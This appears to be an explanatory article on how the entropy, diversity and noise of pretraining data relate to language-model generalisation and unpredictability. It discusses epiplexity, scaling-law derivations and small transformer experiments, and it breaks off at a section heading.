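# Entropy of training data and its effect on the generalisation and unpredictability of large language models

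## What entropy, diversity and noise in training data mean

Large language models are computer programs that process and produce text. A developer makes one by taking a neural network, a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters, and tuning those numbers until the network predicts a very large body of text well. Developers call this stage pretraining, and it comes before any further training that turns the model into a chatbot or a coding assistant. Most of the text comes from the web, and its quality and content vary widely. One page repeats the same legal notice, another contains a mathematical proof, and a third is a string of garbled characters.

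People who work with training text often describe it as having high or low entropy. The word has an exact meaning in information theory, the mathematics of communication that Claude Shannon founded in 1948, but people also use it loosely for noise (content with no pattern to learn), diversity (how many kinds of content there are) and complexity (how elaborate the patterns are). Researchers want to know whether more varied data helps a model handle new cases, and whether it also makes the model's behaviour harder to predict. An answer about "entropy" in general would be of little use, because a corpus can be high in one of these three properties and low in the others.

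### How pretraining works

A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which may be words, parts of words or punctuation marks. OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, uses 100,278 distinct tokens. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) reports that the model's tokens average 4.79 characters in C4, a large collection of web pages.

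The model receives a run of tokens from a real document and assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The surprise at that position is log₂(1/q) bits, where q is the probability the model gave to the token that actually follows, so a probability of 1/2 gives 1 bit of surprise and 1/8 gives 3 bits. The average surprise over all positions is the cross-entropy loss. During training, an optimisation procedure called gradient descent changes the model's parameters in small steps to lower this loss, over a very large number of tokens (4 trillion for OLMo 2 1B).

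In 1951 Shannon estimated the predictability of English by asking people to guess the next character of a text. Scheibner and colleagues point out that training a language model essentially optimises performance at this guessing game.

### Entropy as a floor under the loss

Entropy is the average number of bits needed to record an outcome drawn from a source. For a source that produces outcome x with probability p(x), the formula is

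H = Σ p(x) · log₂(1/p(x)).

If four tokens can come next and all are equally likely, each has probability 1/4 and carries log₂ 4 = 2 bits of surprise, so the entropy is 2 bits. If one token instead has probability 0.7 and the other three have 0.1 each, the common token contributes 0.7 × 0.515 = 0.36 bits and each rare one contributes 0.1 × 3.32 = 0.33 bits. The entropy is then only about 1.36 bits, because the next token is easier to predict even though there are still four possibilities.

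Printed English is much more predictable than a random string of letters. Shannon estimated that it carries about 1 bit per character, while 26 letters and a space could carry up to 4.8 bits (recounted in Zhong, Sivan and colleagues, 2026, *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*). Most of that predictability comes from context. The next word is almost certain after "the United States of" but much harder to predict after "my favourite food is". Conditional entropy is the uncertainty about the next token given the preceding text, averaged over texts.

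Conditional entropy falls as the context gets longer, quickly at first and then slowly. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) describes the decline as a power law, in which the excess over the long-run limit shrinks in proportion to n^−γ, where n is the number of preceding tokens. The paper estimates γ at about 0.33 for TinyStories, a set of machine-written children's stories, and about 0.27 for a set of Wikipedia articles, so each doubling of the context removes about a fifth of the excess in the stories and a sixth in the articles. On web pages, Scheibner and colleagues found that the average surprise was still falling after about 10,000 characters of context, and that a growing share of tokens became almost certain.

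A model's loss depends on the text and also on how well the model fits it. Write P for the true probabilities of the next token and Q for the model's. The tokens arrive according to P, but the model's surprise depends on Q, so the cross-entropy is Σ P · log₂(1/Q). Adding and subtracting Σ P · log₂(1/P) splits this into two parts:

cross-entropy = Σ P · log₂(1/P) + Σ P · log₂(P/Q) = entropy of the data + divergence of the model from the data.

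The divergence (Kullback–Leibler divergence) is never negative, and it is zero only when Q equals P. For the earlier source with probabilities 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, an untrained model that gives each token 0.25 has a loss of 2 bits, of which 1.36 are entropy and 0.64 are divergence. An overconfident model that gives the common token 0.9 and divides the rest equally has a loss of 1.58 bits. A perfect model has a loss of 1.36 bits, and further training cannot lower it on fresh text from the same source. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) gives the same identity for language models, with conditional entropy as the irreducible term, so a larger model or more data reduces only the divergence.

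Nobody knows P for real language, so the floor has to be estimated. One method is to train models of many sizes, fit a curve to their losses, and find the constant that the curve approaches. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) treats that constant as an estimate of the data's entropy, under assumptions about infinite data and computing power. Another method is to use a good model's loss as an upper bound. Zhong and colleagues ran a 70-billion-parameter Llama model over 925 stories from Reddit and obtained 2.56 nats per token, or about 3.7 bits (a nat is the equivalent unit for natural logarithms, equal to 1.44 bits). At three to four characters per token, that is roughly one bit per character, close to Shannon's figure from seventy years earlier.

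Entropy is a property of a source, meaning a probability distribution. Strictly speaking, a single text has no entropy, as *Excess entropy in natural language* (2011) notes. A model can therefore push its loss on training text below the entropy floor by memorising passages it sees often enough, but this does not help it predict new passages from the same source.

### Three toy corpora

Three artificial corpora, each with 100,000 lines of eight tokens, illustrate how much we can tell from a corpus's entropy about what a model can learn from it.

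The repeated corpus contains one line, "the keys near the cabinet rattle loudly .", 100,000 times. In the random corpus, each token is drawn independently from a list of 1,024 words. Every line of the grammar corpus follows the same pattern as the line about the keys: "the", a noun, "near", "the", a second noun, a verb, an adverb and a full stop. There are 64 nouns, half of them singular and half plural, 32 verbs, each with a singular and a plural form, and 16 adverbs. The verb must agree with the first noun, even though the second is closer.

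The grammar corpus has an entropy of 21 bits per line, or 2.625 bits per token. Each of the two nouns contributes 6 bits, and the adverb contributes 4. The verb contributes 5, because its number follows from the first noun and only the choice among 32 verbs is left. The other tokens contribute nothing.

| Corpus | Entropy per token | Smallest compressed size | Distinct lines | What a model can learn |
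|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated | 0 bits | a few dozen bytes | 1 | one sentence |
| Random | 10 bits | 1,000,000 bytes | 100,000 | that all words are equally common |
| Grammar | 2.625 bits | about 262,500 bytes, plus the rules | about 98,000 | word classes, word order, agreement at a distance |

The random corpus has by far the highest entropy, at 10 bits per token, but it is the only corpus with no pattern, so all of that entropy is noise. Counting distinct lines barely distinguishes it from the grammar corpus. Only in the grammar corpus does a model benefit from learning something general. The grammar allows about 2.1 million sentences, and the corpus contains fewer than 5% of them, so a model can handle the rest if it has learned the rules, but not if it has only memorised lines.

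Corpora with the same entropy can contain different amounts of structure. The idea that the most useful data lies between order and disorder is common in the study of complex systems, but *The Organization of Intrinsic Computation* (2008) warns against building it into a definition, and the toy corpora show why. A mixture of 73,750 lines of the repeated corpus and 26,250 lines of the random one has an average entropy of exactly 2.625 bits per token, the same as the grammar corpus, but it has almost no structure because a model can learn only one sentence and a word list from it. The grammar corpus has more structure. Changing its agreement rule so that the verb is plural when exactly one of the two nouns is plural would add more still, since the verb would then depend on both nouns, but the entropy would remain 2.625 bits.

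It therefore helps to treat noise, diversity and complexity as properties that can vary separately. Swapping every tenth word of the grammar corpus for a random one adds noise. Adding questions, commands and sentences about other subjects makes the corpus more diverse, because it then contains more kinds of thing. The two-noun rule makes it more complex without adding a new kind of sentence. *Computational Mechanics*, a theoretical paper on pattern and prediction, makes a similar distinction in general terms, describing structure as a coordinate "orthogonal" to randomness. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, sort realistic data in a similar way. They put repetitive code and plain colour gradients at one end, and configuration files full of random keys and pictures with shuffled pixels at the other. They place the inner workings of an algorithm and photographs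 of animals in between. Epiplexity is their name for the amount of structure that a learner with limited computation can extract.

Diversity, complexity and noise are usually hard to separate in real text. A web page is effectively noise to a model trained on no other page in the same language, but it becomes learnable once the training data includes thousands of them. Adding sources to a corpus usually raises all three together, which is the main difficulty in interpreting experiments on real data.

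### The usual measures

Researchers use several measures in practice, and each of them captures a different mixture of the three properties.

- Compressed size: the length of the data after a program such as gzip has shortened it, relative to the original length.
- Counts of distinct structures: how many different words, phrases, sentence patterns, tasks or topics occur.
- Distances between text embeddings: an embedding is a list of numbers that represents the content of a passage, and widely scattered embeddings indicate varied content (the diversity coefficient is a measure of this family).
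- A model's loss: the average surprise of an already trained model at the text.

Compression programs miss much of the structure of language. One program's entropy estimate for *Moby Dick* was well above the Shannon entropies that *Dynamic Entropies, Long-Range Correlations and Fluctuations in Complex Linear Structures* gives for the same book. A model's loss is a tighter measure, but it depends on the model's training data. Scheibner and colleagues found poems markedly harder to predict than web pages or Wikipedia articles, but did not establish whether this was due to poetry itself or to its place in the models' training data. Neither measure distinguishes a random key from a surprising argument. Counts and embedding distances come closer to measuring diversity in the sense used here, although garbled text can inflate both.

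### Generalisation

A model generalises when it applies what it has learned to cases that were not in its training data. In-distribution test cases come from the same source as the training data. For the grammar corpus, these would be new sentences from the remaining 95%. Out-of-distribution cases differ systematically from the training data. For example, "the keys near the cabinet near the doors rattle loudly ." has one more phrase than any training sentence. A model that made the verb agree with the noun four words back would get this sentence wrong, because that noun is "cabinet" instead of "keys".

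The loss on held-out text from the same source measures generalisation in distribution, and the entropy of that source sets a lower limit on the loss. No comparable formula covers generalisation out of distribution. Two models can have the same loss on ordinary sentences but perform differently on longer ones if they have learned different rules. When the training corpus is as broad as the web, it is also hard to tell what is out of distribution, because few people can check whether the corpus already contains something similar.

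### Three senses of unpredictability

Everyday complaints that a language model is "unpredictable" can refer to quite different things.

Sampling variation is the difference between answers that one model gives to the same prompt. For example, a person who asks a chatbot twice for a dinner idea may get lentil soup and then fried rice. This happens because the model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the software running it usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. If the software always picks the most probable token instead, most of this variation disappears.

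Run variation is the difference in behaviour between models trained identically except for the random seed, the number that fixes chance elements such as the initial parameters and the order of the data. These models can respond differently to unfamiliar inputs. Ordinary users don't notice run variation because they use only the one model that a company has released.

Input sensitivity means that a small, rare or adversarial change to the input causes a large change in behaviour. For example, mistyping one letter of an address in a navigation system can send a driver to another town. In a language model, the change might be a typing error, a reordered list, or a string of characters that an attacker designed to have this effect.

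The entropy of the training data relates differently to variation between samples, between training runs and between phrasings of a prompt. Its link with sampling variation follows almost directly from the formula for cross-entropy. The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal those of the data, so where the data contains many possible continuations, a well-trained model will assign probability to many of them. The formula does not imply that two training runs will disagree, or that a misplaced comma in a prompt will change the answer, so those effects have to be tested by experiment. A model may well vary its wording every time while the substance of its answers stays very stable across seeds and phrasings.

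### Predictable loss, unpredictable abilities

Another kind of surprise concerns developers more than users. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) observes that the overall loss of large models follows smooth curves as developers add parameters, data and computing power, while specific capabilities and outputs do not. The clearest example in the paper is three-digit addition in OpenAI's GPT-3 models. Models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of the sums right, the 13-billion-parameter model got 8% right, and the 175-billion-parameter model got 80% right. The loss curve showed no sign of this jump. The paper compares this to the weather, where a single day is much harder to forecast than a seasonal average. Similarly, the loss is an average over a large amount of text, and any one task is a tiny part of that text.

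Ganguli and colleagues note that outputs can vary even for a fixed input, and that developers cannot test every input in advance. Players of AI Dungeon, a game that adapted GPT-3 for fantasy role-play, found inputs that made the model discuss any topic they liked. The paper does not examine whether more varied training data makes either problem worse. Entropy appears only in a footnote, as the fundamental limit on how far the loss can fall.

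A later paper, *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025), re-examined existing data on how pretraining loss relates to performance at particular tasks. It found that the data closely fit a linear trend in only 39% of cases, and that seemingly harmless changes to the experimental set-up could completely change the trend. But *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a 2025 result by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that pretraining loss does correspond to capability when the pretraining data stays the same, even if the model size, architecture or tokenizer changes.

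Studies of data entropy break that condition because they change the data on purpose. A loss of 2.7 bits per token would be close to perfect on the grammar corpus and impossible on fresh lines of the random one, so comparing the two models' losses would mostly measure the difference between the lowest losses possible on each corpus. To find out how a change of data has affected a model, researchers have to test both models on the same data.

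## What theory says about entropy, structure and generalisation

A model's final loss is a poor measure of how much the model had to learn to reach it. Of the three toy corpora above, the repeated one leads to the lowest loss and the random one to the highest, yet a model learns little from either that would help it with other text.

Two theories from early 2026 try to address more than a model's final loss. Finzi and colleagues split the information in a dataset into structure and randomness, and argue that a model can reuse the structure on other kinds of data. Cagnetta and colleagues use the statistics of a text to work out how quickly more training data lowers a model's loss on new text of the same kind.

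### A code in two parts

Suppose someone wants to send a dataset to a colleague in as few bits as possible. She can first send a program that assigns a probability to every possible dataset, then send the actual dataset in a code built from those probabilities, so that likely data take few bits. A longer program can capture more patterns and shorten the second message, but it makes the first message longer. The minimum description length principle, a long-standing idea in statistics, favours the program that minimises the combined length of the two messages.

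Finzi and colleagues add a limit on computing time. They write X for the whole dataset and T for the time limit, and consider only programs that can both calculate probabilities and generate samples within that limit. From these they choose

P* = the program P that minimises |P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)],

where |P| is the length of the program in bits and E is the average over the datasets that the source could produce. The two parts of the minimum are the two quantities of the theory:

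- epiplexity, S_T(X) = |P*|, the length of the best program;
- time-bounded entropy, H_T(X) = E[log₂ 1/P*(X)], the expected length of the data once the colleague has that program.

In the grammar corpus, a program that contains the word lists and the word order, but no agreement rule, has to treat all 64 verb forms as possible, so it needs 6 bits to encode each verb. Adding the rule reduces this to 5 bits, which saves 100,000 bits over 100,000 lines. The rule takes perhaps a few hundred bits, mostly to mark which nouns and verb forms are plural, so the shortest code includes it. In a corpus of 50 lines, the rule would save only 50 bits, and the shortest code would leave it out. Epiplexity therefore usually grows with the size of the dataset, because with more data, more elaborate rules can save more bits than they take to describe.

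Epiplexity also usually grows with computing power, since a learner with more time can use patterns that previously took too much computation. But in one experiment with cellular automata, it dropped abruptly once the model had enough computing power to simulate the simple underlying rule directly.

### Noise, repetition and pseudorandom output

Three simple sources show what the definitions separate. Each produces a string of n bits.

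| Source | Shannon entropy | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise | n bits | about n bits | a small constant |
| 0101… or 1010…, with equal probability | 1 bit | a small constant | a small constant |
| Pseudorandom output from a k-bit seed | at most k bits | about n bits | about a small constant |

For noise, the best program is a very short one that gives every string the same probability, so all the information is random. The alternating pattern also needs only a short program, but it contains almost no random information. Ordinary entropy distinguishes these two sources, but it does not show that they have equally little structure.

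The reason for the time limit is the pseudorandom generator, a fixed procedure that stretches a short random seed into a long string that looks random. If a 256-bit seed produces a million bits of output, the output's Shannon entropy is at most 256 bits, because the seed determines the whole string. An observer with unlimited time could try every seed and find the right one. Finzi and colleagues prove that for an observer limited to polynomial time (running time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length), the output has nearly a million bits of time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity. Data from a very simple program can therefore be noise to a language model. Their proof assumes that cryptographically secure generators exist, which most cryptographers believe but nobody has proved.

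Proving that any data have high epiplexity is much harder. Under a similar cryptographic assumption, Finzi and colleagues show that some sources have epiplexity that grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the data's length. This lower bound grows far more slowly than the power law they estimate for some natural data. The claim that ordinary text is rich in structure therefore depends on measurements.

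A learner may also need more structure than the source used. A mystery writer can choose the culprit first and then invent the clues, but a model that predicts the culprit's name has to reason from the clues. Finzi and colleagues tested a small version of this problem using a random table of the probabilities that each of eight symbols follows another. They showed the model all, part or none of the table, then had it predict a sequence of 512 symbols generated from the full table. The model only had to look up probabilities when it saw the whole table, and only had to estimate them from the sequence so far when it saw none of it. Estimated epiplexity was higher when they hid only part of the table, because the model then learned to do both, even though the program that generated the sequence never estimated anything.

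### Estimating structure from a loss curve

Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues use neural networks and estimate how many bits it takes to describe a trained one. They do this by describing the training process rather than listing all the network's parameters, which would greatly overstate the figure because many parameters may hold little information.

The simpler of their two methods is called prequential coding. The sender and the receiver start with identical untrained models. The sender encodes the first piece of training data with the current model, both sides train on it, and they repeat this for the next piece. At the end, the receiver has the data and an identical trained model. The total number of bits sent is the area under the loss curve. Encoding the same data with the final model would have taken fewer bits, and the difference is the estimate of what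 the model absorbed:

|P| ≈ Σ [log₂ 1/P_i(Z_i) − log₂ 1/P_M(Z_i)],

where Z_i is the i-th piece of data, P_i is the model just before it trains on that piece, and P_M is the final model. On a graph, this is the area between the loss curve and a horizontal line at the final loss. If a model averages 4 bits of loss per token over a billion tokens and finishes at 3.5 bits, the estimate is 500 million bits, or about 62 megabytes. Noise gives a flat curve and easy data give a curve that drops almost at once, so both have a small area. A large area requires a loss that keeps falling for a long time.

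Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that this estimate is not rigorous. It subtracts one upper bound from another, which does not produce a bound, and it does not guarantee that the implied program runs within the time limit. Their stricter method comes from *Requential Coding* (2026). A student model trains on its own samples, which a stronger teacher model selects. The sender only has to transmit which sample the teacher chose. Each choice takes roughly as many bits as the divergence between the two models, and the total is the length of the student's description. The stricter method takes 2 to 10 times as long to run as the simpler one. The simpler estimates are typically several times larger, but the two methods mostly rank similar datasets in the same order.

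A larger area can also be a sign of worse generalisation. In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) call this area prequential regret and study networks that fit their training labels almost perfectly. They prove that, for these networks, the expected regret is an upper limit on the description length of the trained parameters, and they use this to derive a limit on the gap between training and test error. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard sets of small labelled photographs, a larger area went with a larger gap, with correlations above 0.9.

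Yang and colleagues ask how well a network will handle new pictures from the same source. A network that needs a long description may have memorised many individual labels. Finzi and colleagues instead ask which data would teach a model the most that it could use elsewhere. Their estimate assumes that the model meets each piece of data for the first time. If a model reads the same text repeatedly and starts to memorise it, the area no longer measures the same thing.

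### Web text, chess and pictures

Finzi and colleagues first compared OpenWebText (a collection of web pages), games from the chess site Lichess, and CIFAR-5M (a large set of small pictures). They trained models of up to 160 million parameters on at most 5 billion tokens and used the stricter estimate. The web text had the most epiplexity, followed by the chess games and then the pictures. The pictures had the most information in total, but over 99% of it was random, mainly the exact values of individual pixels.

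Epiplexity was a tiny fraction of the total for all three sources, so that percentage is less informative than the absolute amounts, which do distinguish them. An extrapolation from published scaling curves to a trillion tokens also put language first and images last. The result depended on how the researchers represented the images, since converting them into more abstract visual tokens raised their epiplexity considerably. The ranking fits the observation that training on text helps with a wider range of other tasks than training on images does, but comparing a few types of data cannot establish the cause.

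In a second experiment, the researchers kept the content fixed and changed only its order, writing each chess game either as the moves followed by the final board position or with the final position first. Both versions have the same Shannon entropy, because H(X) + H(Y|X) = H(Y) + H(X|Y). They differ for a model with limited computation, which can replay the moves to work out the final position but has to infer the moves when the position comes first. With more compute, the board-first order had higher time-bounded entropy and higher epiplexity. With little compute, the difference disappeared, probably because the models had learned only surface patterns that both versions share.

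The researchers then trained both models further on two new tasks. The models performed about equally well at chess puzzles, but the board-first model was significantly more accurate at judging which side was ahead and by how much. It transferred better despite its worse pretraining loss, as one would expect if the harder order had forced it to learn more about positions. But the judging task presents each position in the same notation that opens every board-first game, so practice with the format may explain part of the gain.

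The third test used existing runs of language models with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on 125 billion tokens from the Pile, a collection of text from many sources. Jiang and colleagues had developed Adaptive Data Optimization (ADO), which draws more text from the sources on which the loss is currently falling fastest. ADO had improved average results on seven tasks compared with ordinary sampling, and Finzi and colleagues found that it had also raised the estimated epiplexity. ADO was not designed to raise epiplexity, and a retrospective comparison cannot show that the extra structure caused the improvement.

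### Choosing and generating data by epiplexity

Su, Potapczynski and colleagues tested the idea more directly in *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (August 2026). They trained separate 124-million-parameter models on the five largest parts of the Pile: scientific papers from arXiv, code from GitHub, medical papers from PubMed, Wikipedia, and web pages (PileCC). Models trained on parts with higher epiplexity had better average scores on seven tasks, with a correlation of 0.88. With only five data points, this is suggestive at best (p = 0.05), and the sources differ in many other ways.

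The Pile also proved a poor dataset for comparing selection methods. A model trained on PileCC alone did better than one trained with ADO, and the results of all the selection methods largely followed how they drew on PileCC. This weakens the earlier evidence from ADO, since its advantage over ordinary sampling may have come from the amount of web text it selected. Web pages are very varied, so the result does not show that narrow data are better.

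Su and colleagues therefore moved to the Common Pile, a newer collection with 30 sources, none of which dominates. Their method, EpiSelect, repeatedly fits a curve to the loss on each source during training. In its simplest form the curve is L(n) = ε + b·n^(−a), where n is the number of tokens from the source that the model has trained on and ε is the estimated floor. The expected gain in epiplexity from one more token is a·(L − ε). If two sources have the same exponent a, one with a loss of 4 and a floor of 3.9 scores a tenth as much as one with a loss of 3 and a floor of 2. The method thus gives little weight to noise, where the loss is high but cannot fall, and to sources the model has already learned. The full version also estimates how much text from one source helps with another. Most of these effects were weak, but a few were strong.

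The table gives average accuracy on ten tasks after 15 billion tokens of training, with the standard deviation over three random seeds.

| Model size | Ordinary sampling | ADO | EpiSelect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million parameters | 38.7% ± 0.5 | 39.4% ± 0.2 | 39.5% ± 0.3 |
| 1.3 billion parameters | 42.2% ± 0.2 | 42.8% ± 0.2 | 43.3% ± 0.1 |

At the smaller model size, EpiSelect and ADO are indistinguishable. At the larger size, EpiSelect is half a percentage point ahead of ADO and 1.1 points ahead of ordinary sampling. This experiment changes the training data directly, so it is stronger evidence than the correlations. However, the effect is small, and both models are tiny by current standards.

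The same researchers also trained a generator to write training text for a learner, with both starting from GPT-2, an older OpenAI model. Their epiplexity reward was based on how much each new batch lowered the learner's loss on everything generated so far. It avoided the problems they found with two other rewards. When they rewarded text that was easy to predict, the generator became repetitive, and 47% of its four-token sequences were repeats, compared with 3% in real web text. When they rewarded learning on the current batch alone, the generator drifted towards noise, and its text was nearly three times as hard for the original GPT-2 to predict, measured by perplexity (the exponential of the loss).

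The benefits for the learner are less clear. After further training on seven language tasks, the learner averaged 76.7, compared with 73.9 for the original model. A learner trained on text from an unmodified GPT-2 averaged 76.0, so most of the gain did not depend on epiplexity. Su and colleagues call these results preliminary and note that the differences between generators were small relative to the variation between seeds. The synthetic text also made every learner somewhat worse at predicting real web pages.

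Finzi and colleagues warn that high epiplexity does not guarantee better performance on any particular task, because it measures the amount of structure regardless of its content. For example, the two-noun agreement rule adds structure to the grammar corpus, but a model that learned it would get ordinary English wrong whenever the second noun was plural. Epiplexity can at most indicate how much structure there is to transfer, and whether that structure is useful depends on the task.

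### Predicting how fast the loss falls

Cagnetta and colleagues try to predict how fast a language model's loss falls as the amount of training text increases, assuming that the model has enough parameters and computing power for the text to be the only limit. A word far back in the context can improve a prediction only if the model has been trained on enough text to detect that words at that distance are related. More data should therefore let the model use longer contexts.

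The first of the derivation's three steps measures correlations between tokens. For each pair of tokens, the researchers compare how often the two occur n positions apart with how often they would by chance. The strength of the strongest pattern falls with distance as n^(−β).

They then compare this signal with the sampling error. Counts from D training tokens have a random error of about 1/√D, so a correlation can be detected when n^(−β) is larger than D^(−1/2). The longest useful context, or prediction horizon, is therefore proportional to D^(1/(2β)).

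Finally, conditional entropy declines towards its long-run limit H∞ in proportion to n^(−γ), as the previous section described. Putting the horizon in place of n gives

L(D) − H∞ ∝ D^(−γ/(2β)),

where L(D) is the loss after training on D tokens. A larger γ means that extra context removes uncertainty quickly. A larger β means that distant relationships fade quickly and take more data to detect. Learning is fastest when γ is large and β is small.

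| Text | γ | β | Predicted exponent, γ/(2β) | Excess loss removed by ten times more data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 0.325 | 0.88 | 0.185 ± 0.013 | about 35% |
| WikiText | 0.265 | 0.94 | 0.141 ± 0.025 | about 28% |

To test the formula, they trained GPT-2-style models on both texts and LLaMA-style models on TinyStories, using different amounts of data. The slopes of the learning curves agreed with the predictions over most of the range, and they did not adjust any part of the formula to fit the curves. The theory also predicts how the learning curves for different context lengths are related. When they rescaled the amount of data by n^(2β) and the loss by n^γ, the curves fell approximately onto one.

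The argument applies only to models that quickly learn to use the context within their horizon, which Cagnetta and colleagues do not expect of shallow networks. They also estimated γ using trained models, although different architectures gave consistent values. The horizon reached only a few tens of tokens in their largest experiments, so the results support the theory only at the scale of a few sentences. Commercial models, by contrast, train on trillions of tokens and accept contexts of 100,000 tokens or more.

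In the formula, the entropy of the data, H∞, appears only as the floor. The speed of learning depends on how the predictable part of the text is spread over distance. Models trained on two corpora with the same entropy can therefore improve at different rates, and the rates can match even when the entropies are very different.

The exponent also links this theory to epiplexity. If the excess loss falls as D^(−α), the area under the learning curve above its final value grows as D^(1−α). With the predicted exponents, ten times as much text would contain about 6.5 times as much estimated structure in TinyStories and 7.2 times as much in WikiText. Text that is learned more slowly therefore gets a higher estimate of structure, because the model is still absorbing information late in training.

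In *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis*, Dębowski (2025) derives a similar scaling law without assuming anything about how fast correlations between tokens decay. He starts from Zipf's law, the observation that a few words are very common while most are rare. This implies that new words keep appearing as a text grows. Under further assumptions, it also implies that the text keeps supplying new information, but at a declining rate.

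His example is an artificial source in which every token names a topic and gives one bit about it, chosen at random but fixed for that topic. The bit adds one bit to the loss when the topic first appears and nothing afterwards. Some topics are common and others rare, so the loss falls as a smooth power law while the model memorises the facts. But knowing some of these facts doesn't help the model predict the others. A smooth learning curve is therefore compatible with pure memorisation, and the area under the curve counts each memorised fact as structure in the same way as a general rule.

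The exponents do not show which mechanism dominates in real models. Dębowski notes that a simple version of the argument, with typical estimates for natural language, predicts an exponent of 0.2 for training data, but Kaplan and colleagues measured about 0.095. Published measurements vary so much that Dębowski doubts any derivation from the text alone could explain them all.

### How the entropy of English falls with context

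Both derivations rely on conditional entropy continuing to fall as the context grows. In December 2025, Scheibner and colleagues measured a slow decline on web pages up to a context of about 10,000 characters. This contradicts Shannon, who thought his guessing experiments showed entropy levelling off at around 100 characters. Three of the four language models Scheibner and colleagues used agreed almost perfectly beyond 1,000 characters. The curve for poems, however, seemed to reach a plateau.

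To check for long-range structure without a model, the researchers also counted how often pairs of characters occur at various distances. Most of the statistical relationship between characters disappeared within 5 to 10 characters, but a small part persisted over thousands. On web pages, this remainder declined very slowly, with mutual information (the number of bits one character reveals about the other) falling roughly as distance to the power −0.12. Cagnetta and colleagues measured a much steeper decline over a few tens of tokens, but they used a different measure and different texts. Their exponents may not hold for very long contexts.

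Scheibner and colleagues also tracked a model of their own during training. Its predictions from short contexts soon neared their final quality, while those from long contexts improved much more gradually. This matches the idea that more data mainly extends the context a model can use.

The reason for the slow decline remains open. Distant words in a text may depend on each other directly, or all the words may depend on something hidden, such as the topic, which a reader identifies more precisely as the text goes on. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026), a theoretical study of randomly generated grammars, gives an explanation of the second kind. It attributes the decline to remaining uncertainty about the grammar behind the text, assuming that a reader who already knew the grammar would gain little from more context.

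### Which kinds of unpredictability the theories cover

These theories bear most directly on sampling variation. Time-bounded entropy and conditional entropy both measure how much uncertainty remains about data after a model has used the patterns available to it. Scheibner and colleagues compared each model's uncertainty about the next token with its surprisal at the token that actually came next. For three of the four models, the two averages agreed closely at long contexts. If one of these models samples tokens from its own probabilities, its output will vary about as much as the real text appears to vary when measured by the model's predictions. The variation is uneven, because some tokens become almost certain while others remain highly uncertain. The fourth model, Qwen3 8B, was more confident than its accuracy justified, so its output would vary less than the text.

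None of this work covers variation between training runs. Epiplexity is defined using a single best program, and in practical estimates of it the random starting point adds only a small constant. Two runs can have nearly the same loss curve, and so get the same estimate, even if they learn different rules. The scaling formula also predicts loss but has no term for disagreement between runs.

The quantities here don't measure input sensitivity because each is an average over a source of data. A rare spelling or an adversarial string contributes almost nothing to such an average, however badly the model responds to it.

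## Small-scale experiments that vary the diversity of training data

To find out which rule a model has learned, researchers often train small transformers on sequences generated by a short program. Transformers are the neural networks behind nearly all current language models. Their central component, attention, lets them use earlier tokens to predict the next one.

Generated data can support causal claims that web text usually cannot, because researchers can change the number of tasks in the data and keep the rest the same. They also know the best possible prediction for each sequence and can be sure that a test case did not occur in training. Small models take little compute to train, so researchers can train many of them and repeat each setting with several random seeds. If only the diversity of the data changes and the models generalise better, diversity must be the cause, at least for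 that kind of data and model.

The experiments below vary the number of tasks in the data, the number of contexts in which each fact appears, and the number of words that can fill a pattern.

### Regression from examples in the prompt

Language models can often pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt, with no change to their parameters, which is called in-context learning. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) examines whether this extends to tasks that were not in the training data.

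Each task is a hidden list of eight numbers, w. A program draws random inputs x, also lists of eight numbers, and computes an output y = w·x + noise for each. To calculate w·x, it multiplies the matching entries and adds the results. The model receives up to 16 pairs of x and y that share the same w, and predicts each y from the pairs before it. To do this well, it has to infer w from the examples.

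Before training, the researchers drew a fixed list of M tasks from a normal distribution. Every training sequence used a task from this list, with new inputs and noise. M went up to about a million, and the variance of the noise stayed the same throughout. Choosing one of M tasks adds log₂ M bits of entropy to each sequence, which is 6 bits for 64 tasks and 15 bits for 32,768.

Two known methods serve as reference points. One is the best possible method for the tasks on the list, a Bayesian average that weights each listed task by how well it explains the examples so far:

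ŵ = Σ p_i · w_i, with p_i proportional to exp(−Σ_j (y_j − w_i·x_j)² / 2σ²).

Here ŵ is the estimate of w, w_i is the i-th task on the list, j runs over the examples and σ² is the variance of the noise. The other is ridge regression, the best method if w could be any draw from the normal distribution:

ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy,

where X contains the example inputs, one per row, y contains their outputs and I is the identity matrix. This is the w that minimises the squared error on the examples plus σ² times the squared length of w. Ridge regression uses no list of tasks.

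Suppose, in a one-dimensional case, that the list contains only the tasks 1 and 3, σ² is 0.25, and the new task is 2.6. After one example with x = 1 and y = 2.6, the Bayesian average gives an estimate of 2.98 and ridge regression gives 2.08. After 16 such examples, the Bayesian average has converged to 3.00, the nearest task on the list, while ridge regression has reached 2.56 and continues to approach 2.6.

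With up to about 2⁶ (64) training tasks, the transformers behaved like the Bayesian average. They were close to optimal on the training tasks and much worse than ridge regression on new ones. With more training tasks, their predictions moved towards ridge regression, and at 2¹⁵ (32,768) they matched it even on new tasks halfway between two training tasks. The Bayesian average still did badly on new tasks at that point, so the transformers did not improve simply because the training tasks had become numerous enough to cover every new one.

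This result is surprising because the Bayesian average has the lowest possible training loss. A transformer that uses ridge regression solves new tasks because it has failed to minimise that loss.

### Locating the threshold

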